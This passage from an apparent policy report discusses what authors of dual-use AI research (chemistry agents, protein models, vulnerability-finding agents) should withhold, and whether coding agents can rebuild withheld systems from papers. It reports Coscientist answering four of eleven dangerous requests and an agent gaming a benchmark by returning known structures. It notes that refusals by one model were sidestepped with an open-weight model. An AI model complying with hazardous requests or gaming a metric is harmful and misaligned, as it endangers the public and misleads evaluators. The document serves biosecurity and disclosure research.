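The missing prompts matter more for the optimisation results than for the claim that the robot made the expected products, which the chemical analysis supports directly. The paper reports that GPT-4 did better than a standard optimisation algorithm, and that the older GPT-3.5 produced few usable attempts because it kept failing to write its answers in the required format. These results are harder to check without the prompts, because a different prompt might have changed either one.

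The full release does not seem to have happened as of December 2026. In the preprint, the authors promised the material "in the later versions of this work", but by December 2023 they had replaced that promise with the condition about US regulation. They named no law, agency or date, so no one can say whether the condition has been met. Scripps AI Enablement's *Coscientist (CMU)*, an undated catalogue entry, lists the code as available on request, but the availability statement does not include that option.

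Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU designed artificially intelligent coscientist automates scientific discovery* calls the work "fully traceable and reproducible" because Coscientist documents each step of the research. This documentation is useful to a laboratory that runs the system but much less useful to outsiders, who have only the examples the authors chose to publish.

Boiko and colleagues also tested the agent with 11 dangerous requests, of which it answered four and refused seven. Eleven requests are too few to estimate a refusal rate reliably, and the result applies only to GPT-4 as it was in early 2023. But the count is enough to show that the safeguards were unreliable, and it gives an attacker nothing to use.

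### ChemCrow's partial release

*ChemCrow* (2023), a preprint about another chemistry agent built on GPT-4, came out at almost the same time with much more public material. This included the main agent setup, 12 of the 18 tools and the records of all the experiments. The tools do jobs such as finding a molecule's price, checking whether it is patented and predicting the product of a reaction.

In an early note on the ChemCrow software package, the authors attributed the missing tools to "API usage restrictions and dual-use concern". (An API is a connection to someone else's software, and its owner can limit who uses it.) A later version mentions only the API restrictions, so anyone who reads it will assume that these restrictions explain every missing tool. Neither version identifies which tools the authors left out for safety. Both warn that the package will not give the same results as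 the paper.

The assessment of the danger also changed. The preprint warned that people could use ChemCrow for malicious purposes relatively easily. The journal version, *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2024), judged the risks similar to those of using the individual open-source tools and concluded that extensive safeguards were "not currently essential". It said that this conclusion should be reconsidered if new tools raised notable new risks.

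The comparison with separate tools is weak, because ChemCrow's contribution is connecting the tools. Bran and colleagues argue in the same article that such agents "empower non-expert researchers" by combining the outputs of tools that experts designed. That combination would presumably help dishonest beginners as well as honest ones. ChemCrow does stop when a request involves a listed chemical weapon or one of its ingredients, but Bran and colleagues describe that check as a way to reduce unintended risks. The release may still have been reasonable, given what chemistry agents could do in 2024. They could have defended it better by estimating what the combination adds for a beginner.

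Other authors name a danger without saying whether it affected what they released. The impact statement in *Protein Design with Agent Rosetta* (2026) warns that someone could prompt the agent to design harmful molecules, and that the agent could give non-experts designs that are confidently wrong. The statement recommends that experts review unusual requests, but it doesn't link either danger to what was released.

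Many authors may never have formally assessed their model's risks. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covered 1,196 models and found documented risk assessments for only 2.5% of them, about 30. Some teams may have assessed the risk privately, and many of the models are probably harmless. But a team with no written assessment will struggle to explain later why it withheld one file and released another.

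### What each item adds

The two chemistry agents show that authors have to make more specific decisions than whether to release the code. The table lists the items they usually have to decide about.

| Item | What it adds to checking | What it adds to misuse | What the two teams did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagram of the parts | Readers can judge whether the design could produce the result | Little, for anyone who knows the field | Both described the parts |
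| Interfaces (what each part receives and returns) | Readers can see where errors could enter and test one part alone | Saves some design work | Both described them |
| Pseudocode | Removes ambiguity about the algorithm | A programmer or coding agent can write a working version | Coscientist: a simpler program; ChemCrow: the main agent code |
| Prompts | Show whether the result depends on hints or wording | May work at once in another system | Coscientist: withheld; ChemCrow: part of the agent setup |
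| Settings | Allow an exact comparison | Save trial and error | Both gave some |
| Failure logs | Show how often the system fails and whether the authors picked its best runs | Show what went wrong and how to get past it | Coscientist: examples; ChemCrow: all runs |
| Data | Others can recompute the results and look for mistakes | Can help train or tune another system | Coscientist: examples only; ChemCrow: evaluation data |
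| Weights | Others can test the exact model | Give away the whole ability, even to people who could not afford the training | Neither team had any to release, because both used GPT-4 |
| Running code | Others can rerun the results | Works for people who do not understand it | Coscientist: withheld; ChemCrow: 12 of 18 tools |

The diagram and the interfaces are the easiest to publish, since they help a checker a lot and an attacker fairly little. One exception is a paper whose dangerous discovery is that connecting two ordinary tools makes them powerful, because the diagram reveals that discovery.

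Failure logs are the item that authors are most likely to misjudge. A full log of an agent recovering from errors is also a troubleshooting guide, but publishing it looks like simple honesty because scientists need to know about failures. Authors can often publish the number of failures and their general causes and withhold the transcripts. For example, a reviewer can learn most of what matters from "The agent failed in 9 of 40 runs, in six of them because it misread an instrument's manual."

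A similar compromise for prompts is to describe them without printing them. Qin and colleagues did this, so readers can at least rule out that the model recognised the task, but they can't tell how much the exact wording contributed.

The way code is packaged also affects how risky it is to publish, though experts disagree about which form is most dangerous. At the National Academies workshop, one participant considered containers (bundles that let a program run on almost any computer) and ready-to-run files riskier than an ordinary code repository. Others pointed out that much of the code in repositories is hard to run. Another participant thought source code could be more dangerous in some cases, because people can adapt it to purposes its authors didn't foresee.

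They were probably thinking of different attackers. A beginner benefits most from a ready-to-run file, while a capable group benefits more from source code it can change. Authors who mainly fear beginners can therefore reduce the risk by publishing readable source code without an installer or a finished package. This helps less than it used to, because a coding agent can often do the packaging.

### Four questions for a doubtful passage

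After sorting the larger items, authors will still be unsure about some sentences. Without agreed tests, reviewers with the lowest tolerance for risk can have outsized influence when authors keep removing information until everyone is satisfied. Diggans described this problem at the workshop, after Twist Bioscience and Microsoft had sent their report on DNA screening to reviewers. He wanted more formal norms for what counts as a significant information hazard. Four questions would at least give reviewers a shared basis for discussion.

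A passage that names a harmful target, such as the particular substance, organism or unpatched program a method worked on, gives readers a starting point that the general result doesn't. Authors can usually name a broad class instead, or say how many targets the method worked on.

When a passage gives an exact value, such as a dose, timing, temperature or threshold, the authors should ask whether their conclusion depends on it. A measured error usually has to stay because readers need it to judge the result, but a machine setting can often be left out. The threshold of a safety filter is a hard case, since a reviewer may want it for the same reason an attacker does. Reporting how often the filter makes mistakes gives the reviewer most of what they need.

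A passage may need to be withheld if it tells readers how to get past a known obstacle. Such passages are easy to miss because they look like modest remarks about what went wrong. Sentences that begin "it only worked once we..." deserve particular attention. The Coscientist paper reports that looking up the instrument's manual was critical when the agent had to use equipment newer than GPT-4's training data. That is a scientific finding, but it is also a tip for anyone building a similar agent. There was good reason to publish it, because it explains why the system worked and the equipment was an ordinary heater and shaker. In a paper about a more dangerous system, a similar sentence might be worth removing.

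One sorting criterion is whether an item runs as it stands, as code, complete prompts and machine-readable protocols often do. A fragment may also run if the missing pieces are standard software anyone can download.

These questions are only for systems that the risk assessment has already identified as dangerous, so a "yes" alone doesn't settle whether to withhold a passage. RAINBOT's assembly guide contains exact values and removes several obstacles, but there is no reason to hide any of it because the robot mixes food colouring. For a dangerous system, authors will often have to cut a passage that removes a hard obstacle or runs without changes. They can more easily replace a harmful target or an exact value with something more general.

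Authors also need to ask these questions about the supplement, figure captions and code comments. A number cut from the main text may still appear in a screenshot. Code repositories are worse because they normally keep every earlier version of a file, so if a team deletes a prompt and then makes the repository public, readers can still find the prompt in the history.

### One passage at two levels

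RAINBOT's dosing system shows how a rewrite works. This version is for someone who wants to build the robot:

> The plunger motor takes 0.354 seconds to dispense 100 microlitres (0.256 seconds, plus 0.098 seconds for every 100 microlitres). The tip needs drying after it is washed, because a leftover drop can throw the dose off by 5 to 20%.

The next version is for someone who wants to know whether to trust the results:

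The motor runs at a fixed speed, so its running time sets the dose. The team corrected the first timing, which dispensed 8 to 59% too much liquid. Liquid left in the tip after washing caused another error of 5 to 20% of a 100-microlitre dose.

The rewrite leaves out the formula and the instruction but keeps the mechanism and the size of the errors. It also includes an error missing from the builder's version, because a sceptic needs to know how badly the first timing worked. A reader of the rewrite can ask whether a 20% dosing error might explain why the same recipe produced a different colour another time.

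It still reveals something, because anyone who reads that leftover liquid spoils the dose will soon think of drying the tip. If the robot handled something dangerous and drying the tip were a hard-won trick, the authors could combine the errors into a single figure, such as "after calibration, doses were within 5% of the target". That would hide both the problem and its solution. It would also stop a sceptic from asking whether the same fault affected the other measurements, so the authors should do it only if the trick is valuable to an attacker.

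### Harmless stand-ins

Authors can avoid some of these cuts by demonstrating the system on a harmless task that requires the same ability as the dangerous one. Sofroniew told the workshop that EvolutionaryScale evaluates its protein models on such "peaceful proxy tasks".

Coscientist's first experiment was of this kind. Gomes said in Scientific American's *The chemist who taught AI to run the lab* that the group gave the robot a plate of food colouring and asked it to "draw something cute", and it drew a fish. ChemCrow planned and made an insect repellent and three catalysts.

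A proxy is good evidence only for the ability it exercises. The fish showed that Coscientist could turn a vague request into precise robot movements, but not that it knew any chemistry, which the carbon-joining reactions tested. A paper should therefore explain which part of the claim each proxy supports, particularly if it also warns about dangers its authors have never tested.

Sometimes no harmless task is close enough to the dangerous one. Héctor García Martín of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory pointed out at the workshop that researchers become less able to predict what new proteins do if security concerns keep them from testing the proteins in a laboratory. He suggested running the risky experiments under strict controls in government facilities.

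Proxy tasks also reduce the risk of publishing the paper much more than the risk of publishing the code. A user chooses Coscientist's target by typing a request, so the code would be equally capable whether it was demonstrated on the fish or on something terrible. Authors who use only harmless examples still have to judge the code by what else it can do.

### Leaving data out of a released model

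Authors who want to release a trained model can try to make it less dangerous by leaving some material out of its training data. They can then publish the code and weights in full.

EvolutionaryScale did this with ESM3, a model that predicts and designs proteins, by excluding millions of viral sequences and filtering out keywords related to pathogens. Sofroniew said the model stayed largely as useful as before but got worse at some tasks, such as predicting viral fitness (how well a virus survives and spreads). He acknowledged that many researchers use such models to study viruses and develop vaccines, and that the exclusion made ESM3 less valuable to them. The company plans to reconsider the decision for future models.

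The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out of its training data viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then performed poorly at predicting the fitness of viruses that infect humans. The exclusion weakened the ability it was meant to weaken, but defenders lost that ability too.

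Excluding data seems to work less well for hacking. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%, so the exclusion removed about a sixth of the improvement that the new model would otherwise have gained.

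The likely reason is that hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming skill, which a company selling a coding model can't remove, while knowledge about human viruses comes from a narrower body of data. One test can't prove this, but it suggests that developers should measure what an exclusion achieved before they describe it as a safeguard. Moonshot's numbers are useful because they include the score without the exclusion and the previous model's score. If the company had reported only the 9.5-point drop, readers might have thought the new model was less dangerous than the old one.

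Leaving data out of an open model's training is a stronger protection when the data is hard to obtain elsewhere, because further training can restore some of the missing ability. This is one reason Bloomfield and colleagues want controls on new pathogen data before AI developers can get it. More than 100 researchers endorsed the general idea of data controls at a meeting for the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists debated the risks of genetic engineering.

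Bloomfield and colleagues sort pathogen data into five levels by what a model could learn from it. The vast majority of biological data would be at level 0, with no restrictions. The highest level is for data from which a model could learn to make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous. They would lift the restrictions on a pathogen's data during a significant outbreak, when fast sharing can save many lives. They also argue that controlling the most sensitive data would make it safer to release models openly.

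The scheme assumes a model learns abilities closely related to its training data. Bloomfield and colleagues admit this may be wrong, because several models already predict viral fitness from genetic sequences without the laboratory measurements that the higher levels are meant to protect. If models can generalise well enough from the less sensitive data, the levels will need revision.

### What to put in a withholding statement

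Authors who withhold something should tell readers, and they can do so in the data and code availability statement that journals already have. *Nature* published AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, without its code. Defending that decision, editor in chief Magdalena Skipper told Retraction Watch (*Nature earns ire over lack of code availability*, 2024) that the journal considers biosecurity when it decides whether code can stay closed. In such cases, she said, it works with authors on alternatives such as pseudocode.

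A good statement lists each withheld item with the reason for withholding it, and separates safety reasons from commercial and licensing ones. It describes what readers get instead and how much worse the substitute performs. It also records who has checked the full system and what they could test. Finally, it gives a date for reviewing the decision and a contact for requests.

The Coscientist paper did several of these things. It listed the withheld items, gave safety as the reason, supplied a simpler program and explained that reviewers had used the real one. It didn't measure how much worse the simpler program was, and its condition for release depended on events outside the research team's control. The problem with ChemCrow's later note is that it omits the safety concern given in the earlier one.

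A better statement need not be long. This one is for an invented agent that looks for flaws in software:

> The authors publish the design, the interfaces, the test tasks and the results of all 200 runs. They withhold the prompts, 3 of the 11 tools and the run transcripts, because readers could use these against unpatched software with little further work. A licence prevents the release of one other tool. The public version solves 61% of the test tasks and the full version solves 78%. Two reviewers ran the full version on tasks they chose themselves. The authors will review their decision on what to withhold by 1 June 2027 and publish the outcome. The university's research security office handles requests for access.

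Reporting both percentages shows readers how much of the result they can reproduce with the public version, and it prevents the authors from implying that the missing parts are unimportant. It also shows an attacker that the withheld parts add 17 percentage points, but the paper would have reported the 78% anyway.

The authors need to explain why they are withholding material without revealing it. "Readers could use these against unpatched software" is specific enough for an editor to question. Naming the software, or explaining which of the three tools made the difference, would reveal part of what they want to protect. They can put those details in a confidential note to the editor.

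Without a review date, withheld material stays closed by default and is easily forgotten, and the people who understand it gradually move on to other jobs. The date commits the authors to rechecking whether the reason for withholding still holds, not to releasing anything. The reason may no longer hold if other teams have since published the same method or vendors have fixed the flaws.

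## Testing what can be rebuilt from the published text

Withholding code protects people only if readers can't rebuild it from the published paper. Authors usually have to guess whether a competent reader could. But researchers have tried to rebuild the code for ordinary machine-learning papers, first by hand and more recently with coding agents, and their results give a rough idea of how much protection withholding code provides.

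### Rebuilding by hand

Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, tried to implement the methods of 255 papers from 1984 to 2017 without looking at the original code. Raff generally counted a paper as reproduced if the new code confirmed at least 75% of its claims, and 162 papers (63.5%) passed. The longest attempt took four and a half years, on and off.

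Raff recorded 26 features of each paper and found that ten correlated with success or failure. The strongest was readability, measured by how many times Raff had to read the paper before finishing an implementation. Raff succeeded with every paper that needed only one reading. This is partly circular, because a method that is easy to implement will also need fewer readings. Papers that gave their settings did better, as did papers with more tables, while papers with more equations per page did worse. Papers with very detailed pseudocode did well, but so did papers with none, and papers with a terse list of steps did worst. Deleting the pseudocode from a clearly written paper may therefore not hinder a good programmer much.

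The most important result for withholding comes from questions that Raff emailed to authors about 50 papers. Raff reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, and one of the 24 whose authors didn't. Authors who answer email may also write clearer papers, so the replies probably don't explain the whole difference, but they must explain some of it. A team that leaves the settings out of a paper and then explains them to a stranger by email has disclosed them without knowing who received them. Teams that withhold details need to agree in advance on which questions they will answer.

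Raff's success rate is that of one experienced person who chose papers out of personal interest. Many of the papers covered well-known algorithms that lecture notes also explain. A new and complicated system would be harder to rebuild, and Raff never managed to reproduce a paper that needed a computing cluster.

Authors who rely on withholding code face a more basic difficulty. Raff argues that a scientifically complete paper should let a reader reproduce the work without the code. *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility* (2022) similarly argues that work others can rerun but not rebuild is "at best, ineffective science". If that is right, the better a paper is as science, the less its authors gain by withholding the code.

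### Six months without AlphaFold 3's code

The release of AlphaFold 3 publicly tested whether pseudocode can replace code. *Nature* published Google DeepMind's paper in May 2024 with pseudocode and a restricted web server. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest. In GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst*, the computational biologist Stephanie Wankowicz recalled that emails circulated within an hour of publication, complaining about the paper's claims: "We can't test them. We can't reproduce them." The signatories predicted that turning the pseudocode into working code would take "months of effort", Retraction Watch reported.

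Although *Nature*'s editor cited biosecurity when defending the missing code, DeepMind said the web server balanced access for researchers against commercial interests, according to Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*. DeepMind's spin-off Isomorphic Labs was using AlphaFold 3 to discover drugs, and the server prevented other people from predicting how proteins would behave with potential drugs. An opinion article in Undark pointed out that DeepMind had consulted 50 experts about risks but had never explicitly given biosecurity as its reason for limiting access. DeepMind's main motive seems to have been commercial.

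DeepMind soon promised to release the code within six months, and released it for non-commercial use on 11 November 2024. It gave the weights only to applicants it approved, and approval took two or three days, according to Goddard's *AlphaFold 3 source code released today* (2024). Several companies had built open tools based on AlphaFold 3 before the release, according to Best of AI's *AI protein-prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now open source* (2024). So withholding the code kept the method exclusive for six months at most.

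Outsiders have rebuilt quantum circuits that Google withheld, as well as AlphaFold 3. But the AlphaFold 3 case shows only what well-funded specialists can do, and a lone reader would have needed much longer in 2024. Academic scientists with no interest in misuse also had to wait or spend months building their own version.

### How coding agents change the answer

A single reader can now hand much of that work to a coding agent. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) gave agents 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference and required them to write all the code themselves, without using the authors' code. The researchers then ran the agents' code on a clean machine, so that an agent couldn't score by copying numbers from the paper.

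The grading works like a tree. With help from each paper's authors, Starace and colleagues broke the 20 papers down into 8,316 small requirements that an agent either meets or fails. Some ask whether the code looks right, some whether it ran, and some whether the results match. The score of each branch is the weighted average of the scores below it:

branch score = sum of (weight × score) ÷ sum of weights

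If a paper has a main experiment with weight 2 and a side experiment with weight 1, an agent that meets 60% of the requirements for the main experiment and none for the side experiment scores (2 × 60% + 0) ÷ 3 = 40%. That agent might not have reproduced any results, because it could have earned all its marks for plausible code.

The best agent in the main experiment, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. People who had or were studying for a doctorate in machine learning also worked on a few of the papers. On three of them, the best of three human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for OpenAI's o1. o1 scored higher in the early hours but mostly stopped improving after the first hour.

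Everyone in the test, human or AI, also received a sheet of clarifications from the paper's authors. An attacker wouldn't have that sheet, and Raff's experience with email suggests that such clarifications help a lot. But the experts' modest score shows how much work it takes to reproduce these papers, so a low score for an agent doesn't prove that the text lacks something essential.

Later PaperBench scores are hard to compare. AiScientist averaged 33.73% in *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (April 2026). In August, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max scored 93, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.8-Max takes on long-horizon AI tasks with 2.4 trillion parameters*. Models improved quickly over those months, but such a large gap probably also reflects differences in how the test was set up. PaperBench has a lighter version that grades only the code, without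 running it, and o1 scored 43.4% on that version compared with 24.4% on the full one.

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring the effect of missing code. It sorts 100 papers from the NeurIPS 2025 conference by what their authors released and selects one result from each for the agents to reproduce.

| What the authors released | Share of papers the best agent reproduced |
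|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 41% |
| Code and data, but no weights | 27% |
| No code | 15% |

Missing code seems to cut an agent's success rate by almost two thirds. However, the comparison is between different papers, and those without code may also be vaguer or describe more complicated systems, so the code itself may matter less than the table suggests. The last figure also represents only five papers out of 33.

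The agents often failed because of problems that a human supervisor could fix. Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average. The most common mistake, in 63 of 400 runs, was writing out the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Salunkhe and colleagues tested no agents from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so a skilled person working with an agent from one of those companies would probably do considerably better than 15%.

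Stronger models still struggle with unfamiliar science. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of them on reproducing simulations from 93 papers in fields such as antenna design, photonics and computational chemistry. The best, GPT-6 Astra, earned 59% of the available marks but fully reproduced only 13 papers. For 71 of the papers, no model managed a full reproduction. The models were reasonably good at building and running the simulations and worst at showing that the results supported the paper's claim.

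That weakness matters more to scientists than to attackers. A scientist needs evidence that the rebuilt system confirms the original result, while an attacker only needs it to work. But attackers who can't tell whether a copy works will waste time on broken ones, and in a laboratory they could waste materials too.

### Why these scores may be too low

Agents are much better at rerunning released code than at rebuilding code that wasn't released. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that the best score on the hardest tasks in CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can rerun released code, rose from 21% in 2024 to 78% with a model from late 2025, when the maintainers declared the benchmark solved. Rebuilding is harder, but we can't predict from 2025 scores how long a paper published now will stay difficult to rebuild.

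Training an agent to replicate papers helps. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) removed result figures from 100 papers and gave agents an hour to recreate each figure by running the experiment or a smaller version of it. They then trained a fairly small model, Faraday, to direct a much larger coding agent. Faraday did better than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine-learning tasks and 60% of the tasks from other sciences. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026), as its title suggests, is about recovering the practical details that papers leave out.

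Removing only the sensitive part of a code repository may also protect less than authors expect. Researchers at Berkeley deleted the code for the main contribution from the repositories of 48 computer science papers and left everything it depends on in place. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5, with five hours for each paper and no internet access, wrote a replacement that beat the authors' version in 28 cases.

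ChemCrow's developers published its code without six of the tools. In a release like this, the remaining code often shows what the missing parts receive and what they have to return, which is a large share of the design work. A team that withholds a dangerous module should check how much the surrounding files reveal about it. It may be safer to publish a separate demonstration program, as the Coscientist team did.

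### Rebuilding biological design tools

*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes the most relevant experiment for systems with dangerous capabilities. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, asked coding agents to recreate selected functions of three biological AI tools. The tools were ProteinMPNN, which proposes a protein sequence that will fold into a given shape; RFdiffusion3, which generates new protein structures; and a molecular design tool that the researchers don't name because its code is commercially sensitive.

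Each agent received either the abstract of the tool's paper or the whole paper. It also had the original training data, one graphics processor and 12 hours, but no internet access. Muthupandiyan and colleagues scored the result as a percentage of the original tool's score on one measure, so 100% means that the copy did equally well on that measure. These are the averages of three attempts at ProteinMPNN:

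| Agent | Abstract only | Full paper |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 101.0% | 109.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 87.1% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.1% | 90.5% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 67.9% | 76.7% |

The full paper added only five to nine percentage points. Removing everything but the abstract would have made the paper nearly useless to scientists and hardly slowed the best agent. (A score above 100% doesn't mean that the copy was a better tool, since the agents were working towards a single measure and the original authors weren't.)

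On the unnamed tool, every agent averaged between 99% and 102% from either text, but the measure could barely distinguish good copies from mediocre ones. RFdiffusion3 was much harder to rebuild. Claude Opus 5 reached 60% on its best attempt and scored below 10% on most of the others. The structures from its better attempts lacked a feature that nearly all of the original tool's structures had. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 100% by returning known structures instead of generating new ones, which Muthupandiyan and colleagues counted as a failure. Attempts cost an average of 13 to 31 US dollars, depending on the tool.

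Two features of the test make rebuilding look easier than it would be for a new system. First, ProteinMPNN's code has been public for years, so the models may have remembered parts of it, and Muthupandiyan and colleagues found moderate evidence that some did. The unnamed tool's code was never public, but that task was too easy to settle the question. Second, all the agents received the training data. If a team's data is private and hard to collect, withholding it may do more to prevent a copy than withholding the code or the methods section. ReproBAIT doesn't test this idea, but the idea is consistent with Bloomfield and colleagues' argument for controlling the most sensitive pathogen data.

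AISI pointed out in *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) that restricting access to a closed tool may not prevent misuse if people can rebuild it from public information. AI companies' safeguards don't prevent such rebuilding. Claude Fable 5 refused ReproBAIT's tasks, but Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download, attempted them and came close to the original ProteinMPNN.

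### Descriptions of software flaws

In security research, a short description of a software flaw can be enough for an AI agent to reproduce it. *CyberGym* (2025) presents a test built from 1,507 known flaws in 188 software projects. An agent receives a description of a flaw and the code from before the fix, and has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. In April 2026 Anthropic reported success rates of 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 83.1% for Claude Mythos Preview.

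Many inputs that trigger a flaw only crash the program, so triggering a flaw is not the same as carrying out an attack. Some of the flaws may also have appeared in the models' training data. Even so, researchers who describe an unpatched flaw but leave out the working example can no longer assume that they have left out the hard part. The agents in CyberGym also sometimes triggered flaws other than the one described, including some that nobody had reported before.

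A successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), covers the whole process of finding, triggering and fixing a flaw, for 920 flaws in 139 projects.

### Where the text is not enough

A reader with a good coding agent can often turn text into software, but needs much more to turn it into a laboratory result. Most beginners failed in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which suggests that tacit knowledge is part of the difficulty.

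*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) analyzed the participants' conversations with the AI models and found that the models often gave incorrect advice and that models from 2026 are more accurate. Some of what looked like a lack of bench skill was therefore bad advice, a problem AI companies have already reduced. But bad AI advice can't explain why nearly everyone in the other half of the trial, who used only the internet, also failed. Tacit knowledge is probably still a barrier for beginners, but authors shouldn't count on it being as strong as the trial first suggested.

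Other studies show the same mixture of fast progress and frequent mistakes. The fourfold gain that Zhang and colleagues measured on computer-based biology problems was an improvement from about 5% to just over 17% after statistical adjustment, so beginners with AI still got most answers wrong. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) tests whether models can reason about laboratory protocols and modify them. Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2%, and the other models scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. Always picking the best of ten answers from Claude Opus 5 would raise its score to about 75%. A trained biologist might manage that, but a beginner usually couldn't tell which answer was best.

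Someone with a correct protocol still has to get equipment and the right materials without attracting attention. Software agents don't remove those obstacles, although a well-equipped laboratory may already have overcome them.

Computing power is a less reliable obstacle than it looks. In RECLAIM, agents made 48 attempts to reproduce papers with the largest budget, 96 hours on a high-end H100 chip, and only one succeeded. The agents spent just 6% of that budget, which is worth 192 dollars at the researchers' rate of 2 dollars an hour. They seem to have failed because the papers were complicated, and the same may be true of the cluster papers that Raff couldn't reproduce. Cost does protect very large models, because a description of how a company trained one is of little use to a reader who can't afford to repeat the training.

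A system like Coscientist lacks that protection because it runs on a model that someone else has already trained. A reader with a good design description and a coding agent could probably build something similar. The remaining barriers are the steps the user has to carry out in the laboratory.

### Trying to rebuild a system before publishing it

Authors could ask coding agents to rebuild the system from a draft of their paper, to find out how much the text reveals. This is an inference from ReproBAIT, which used published papers. An unpublished draft would be a better test in one way, because it can't have been in the models' training data.

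The team would prepare several sets of documents and give each to fresh copies of the same agents, working on an isolated machine. One set would contain only relevant literature that is already public, to show what agents can do without the new paper. Another would add the version that the team plans to publish, and a third would add the complete draft. The team would judge each rebuilt system on a harmless stand-in task. These results are invented:

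| What the agents receive | Successful rebuilds in 30 attempts |
|---|---|
| Public literature | 3 |
| Public literature and the planned paper | 6 |
| Public literature and the complete draft | 21 |

In this example, the planned paper raises the success rate from 10% to 20%, which is a direct estimate of its uplift for someone using these agents. The complete draft would have raised it to 70%, so the cuts remove most of the uplift. If the planned paper had led to about as many successes as the complete draft, the team would have learned that its cuts mostly hurt honest readers. It would then have to cut something more important or reconsider whether to publish. If agents could usually rebuild the system from the public literature alone, withholding the paper's details would do little to stop anyone from building it.

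A team should run enough attempts to make a failure meaningful. If agents fail in all of n independent attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), with 95% confidence, which is 26% for ten attempts and 9.5% for 30. Thirty attempts would cost about 940 dollars at the average price of ReproBAIT's most expensive tool. Even at a 9.5% success rate, an attacker who could make 20 independent attempts would have an 86% chance of at least one success. In ReproBAIT, Claude Opus 5's three attempts to rebuild RFdiffusion3 from the full paper scored 7.4%, 60.0% and 1.1%, and anyone trying to copy the tool would have kept the second.

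The test is itself risky because each success creates another copy of the dangerous system, along with an agent transcript that would serve as a guide to building it. The team would need to restrict access to both and delete them afterwards. Using a company's model also means sending that company the draft. A team can avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own machines. For the most dangerous systems, even a contained copy may be too risky. The team could then test only a harmless part, or skip the test and assume that a capable reader can rebuild the whole system.

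A failure to rebuild the system can also mislead. The model may have refused, or given up early as the agents in RECLAIM did, and an expert working with it might have succeeded. A failure with today's models is also weak evidence about next year's, so authors should record which models they used and repeat the test when they review their decision to withhold material.

If capable agents and the experts guiding them can't rebuild the system from the planned paper, that helps keep attackers out, but most honest scientists won't be able to rebuild it either. The authors will then need another way to convince those scientists that the result is real.

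## Proving a result while withholding the method

Authors who have made a system hard to rebuild still want other scientists to believe it works. They can let journal reviewers try it in private, publish a fingerprint of the secret material, publish a cryptographic proof, or show everything to an outside assessor who reports back. The table lists these methods roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Method | What it shows | What readers still take on trust |
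|---|---|---|
| Private access for reviewers | A few people tried the system and did not object | The reviewers' skill, effort and independence |
| Hash commitment | Once opened, that the authors had this exact document by a certain date | Everything, until the authors open it |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A secret object passes a public test | That the test fits the claim and the proving software works |
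| Outside assessor | Someone independent examined the withheld evidence and reached a conclusion | The assessor's judgement, and that the authors showed them what mattered |

Whether a zero-knowledge proof or an assessor is more useful depends on the claim. The proof gives much more certainty, but only about things a computer program can test. An assessor can also ask whether the authors ran the right test.

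### Private access for reviewers

Coscientist's reviewers used the system through a web application. A reviewer with this kind of access will notice if a system doesn't work or works only on the authors' own examples. But using a system doesn't reveal why it works, and a web page could hide stored answers or a human operator.

Reviewers can rule out stored answers by choosing their own tasks, and they don't need many. Suppose the authors claim a 78% success rate, and the system solves 15 of the reviewers' 20 tasks. A system that succeeded half the time would solve 15 or more only about 2% of the time. If the paper reports that result, readers learn much more than from a statement that reviewers "had access".

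Anthropic uses private checking on a much larger scale. Its Claude models search open-source software for security flaws, and six outside security firms try to reproduce the findings before anyone publishes the details. On its vulnerability disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) reports that by 2 November the firms had confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 findings they had reviewed (94.2%).

This is better evidence than most peer review provides, because the firms reproduce each flaw and Anthropic publishes how often they find nothing. However, Anthropic chose and hired the firms, and they had reviewed only 17% of the 37,966 candidates. They started with the most serious, so that rate may not hold for the rest.

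### How a hash commitment works

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, and the same file always gives the same string. A toy version is simple enough to work out by hand. Number the letters from A = 1 to Z = 26. Start from zero, and for each letter multiply the running total by 31 and add the letter's number. At the end, keep the last three digits. For a document that consists of the word POT:

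- P: 0 × 31 + 16 = 16
- O: 16 × 31 + 15 = 511
- T: 511 × 31 + 20 = 15,861, which leaves 861

The author publishes 861 today and keeps the word, POT, secret. When the author later reveals the word, anyone can repeat the sum and check that it gives 861. If the author had swapped POT for COT, the sum would give 368 and readers would notice.

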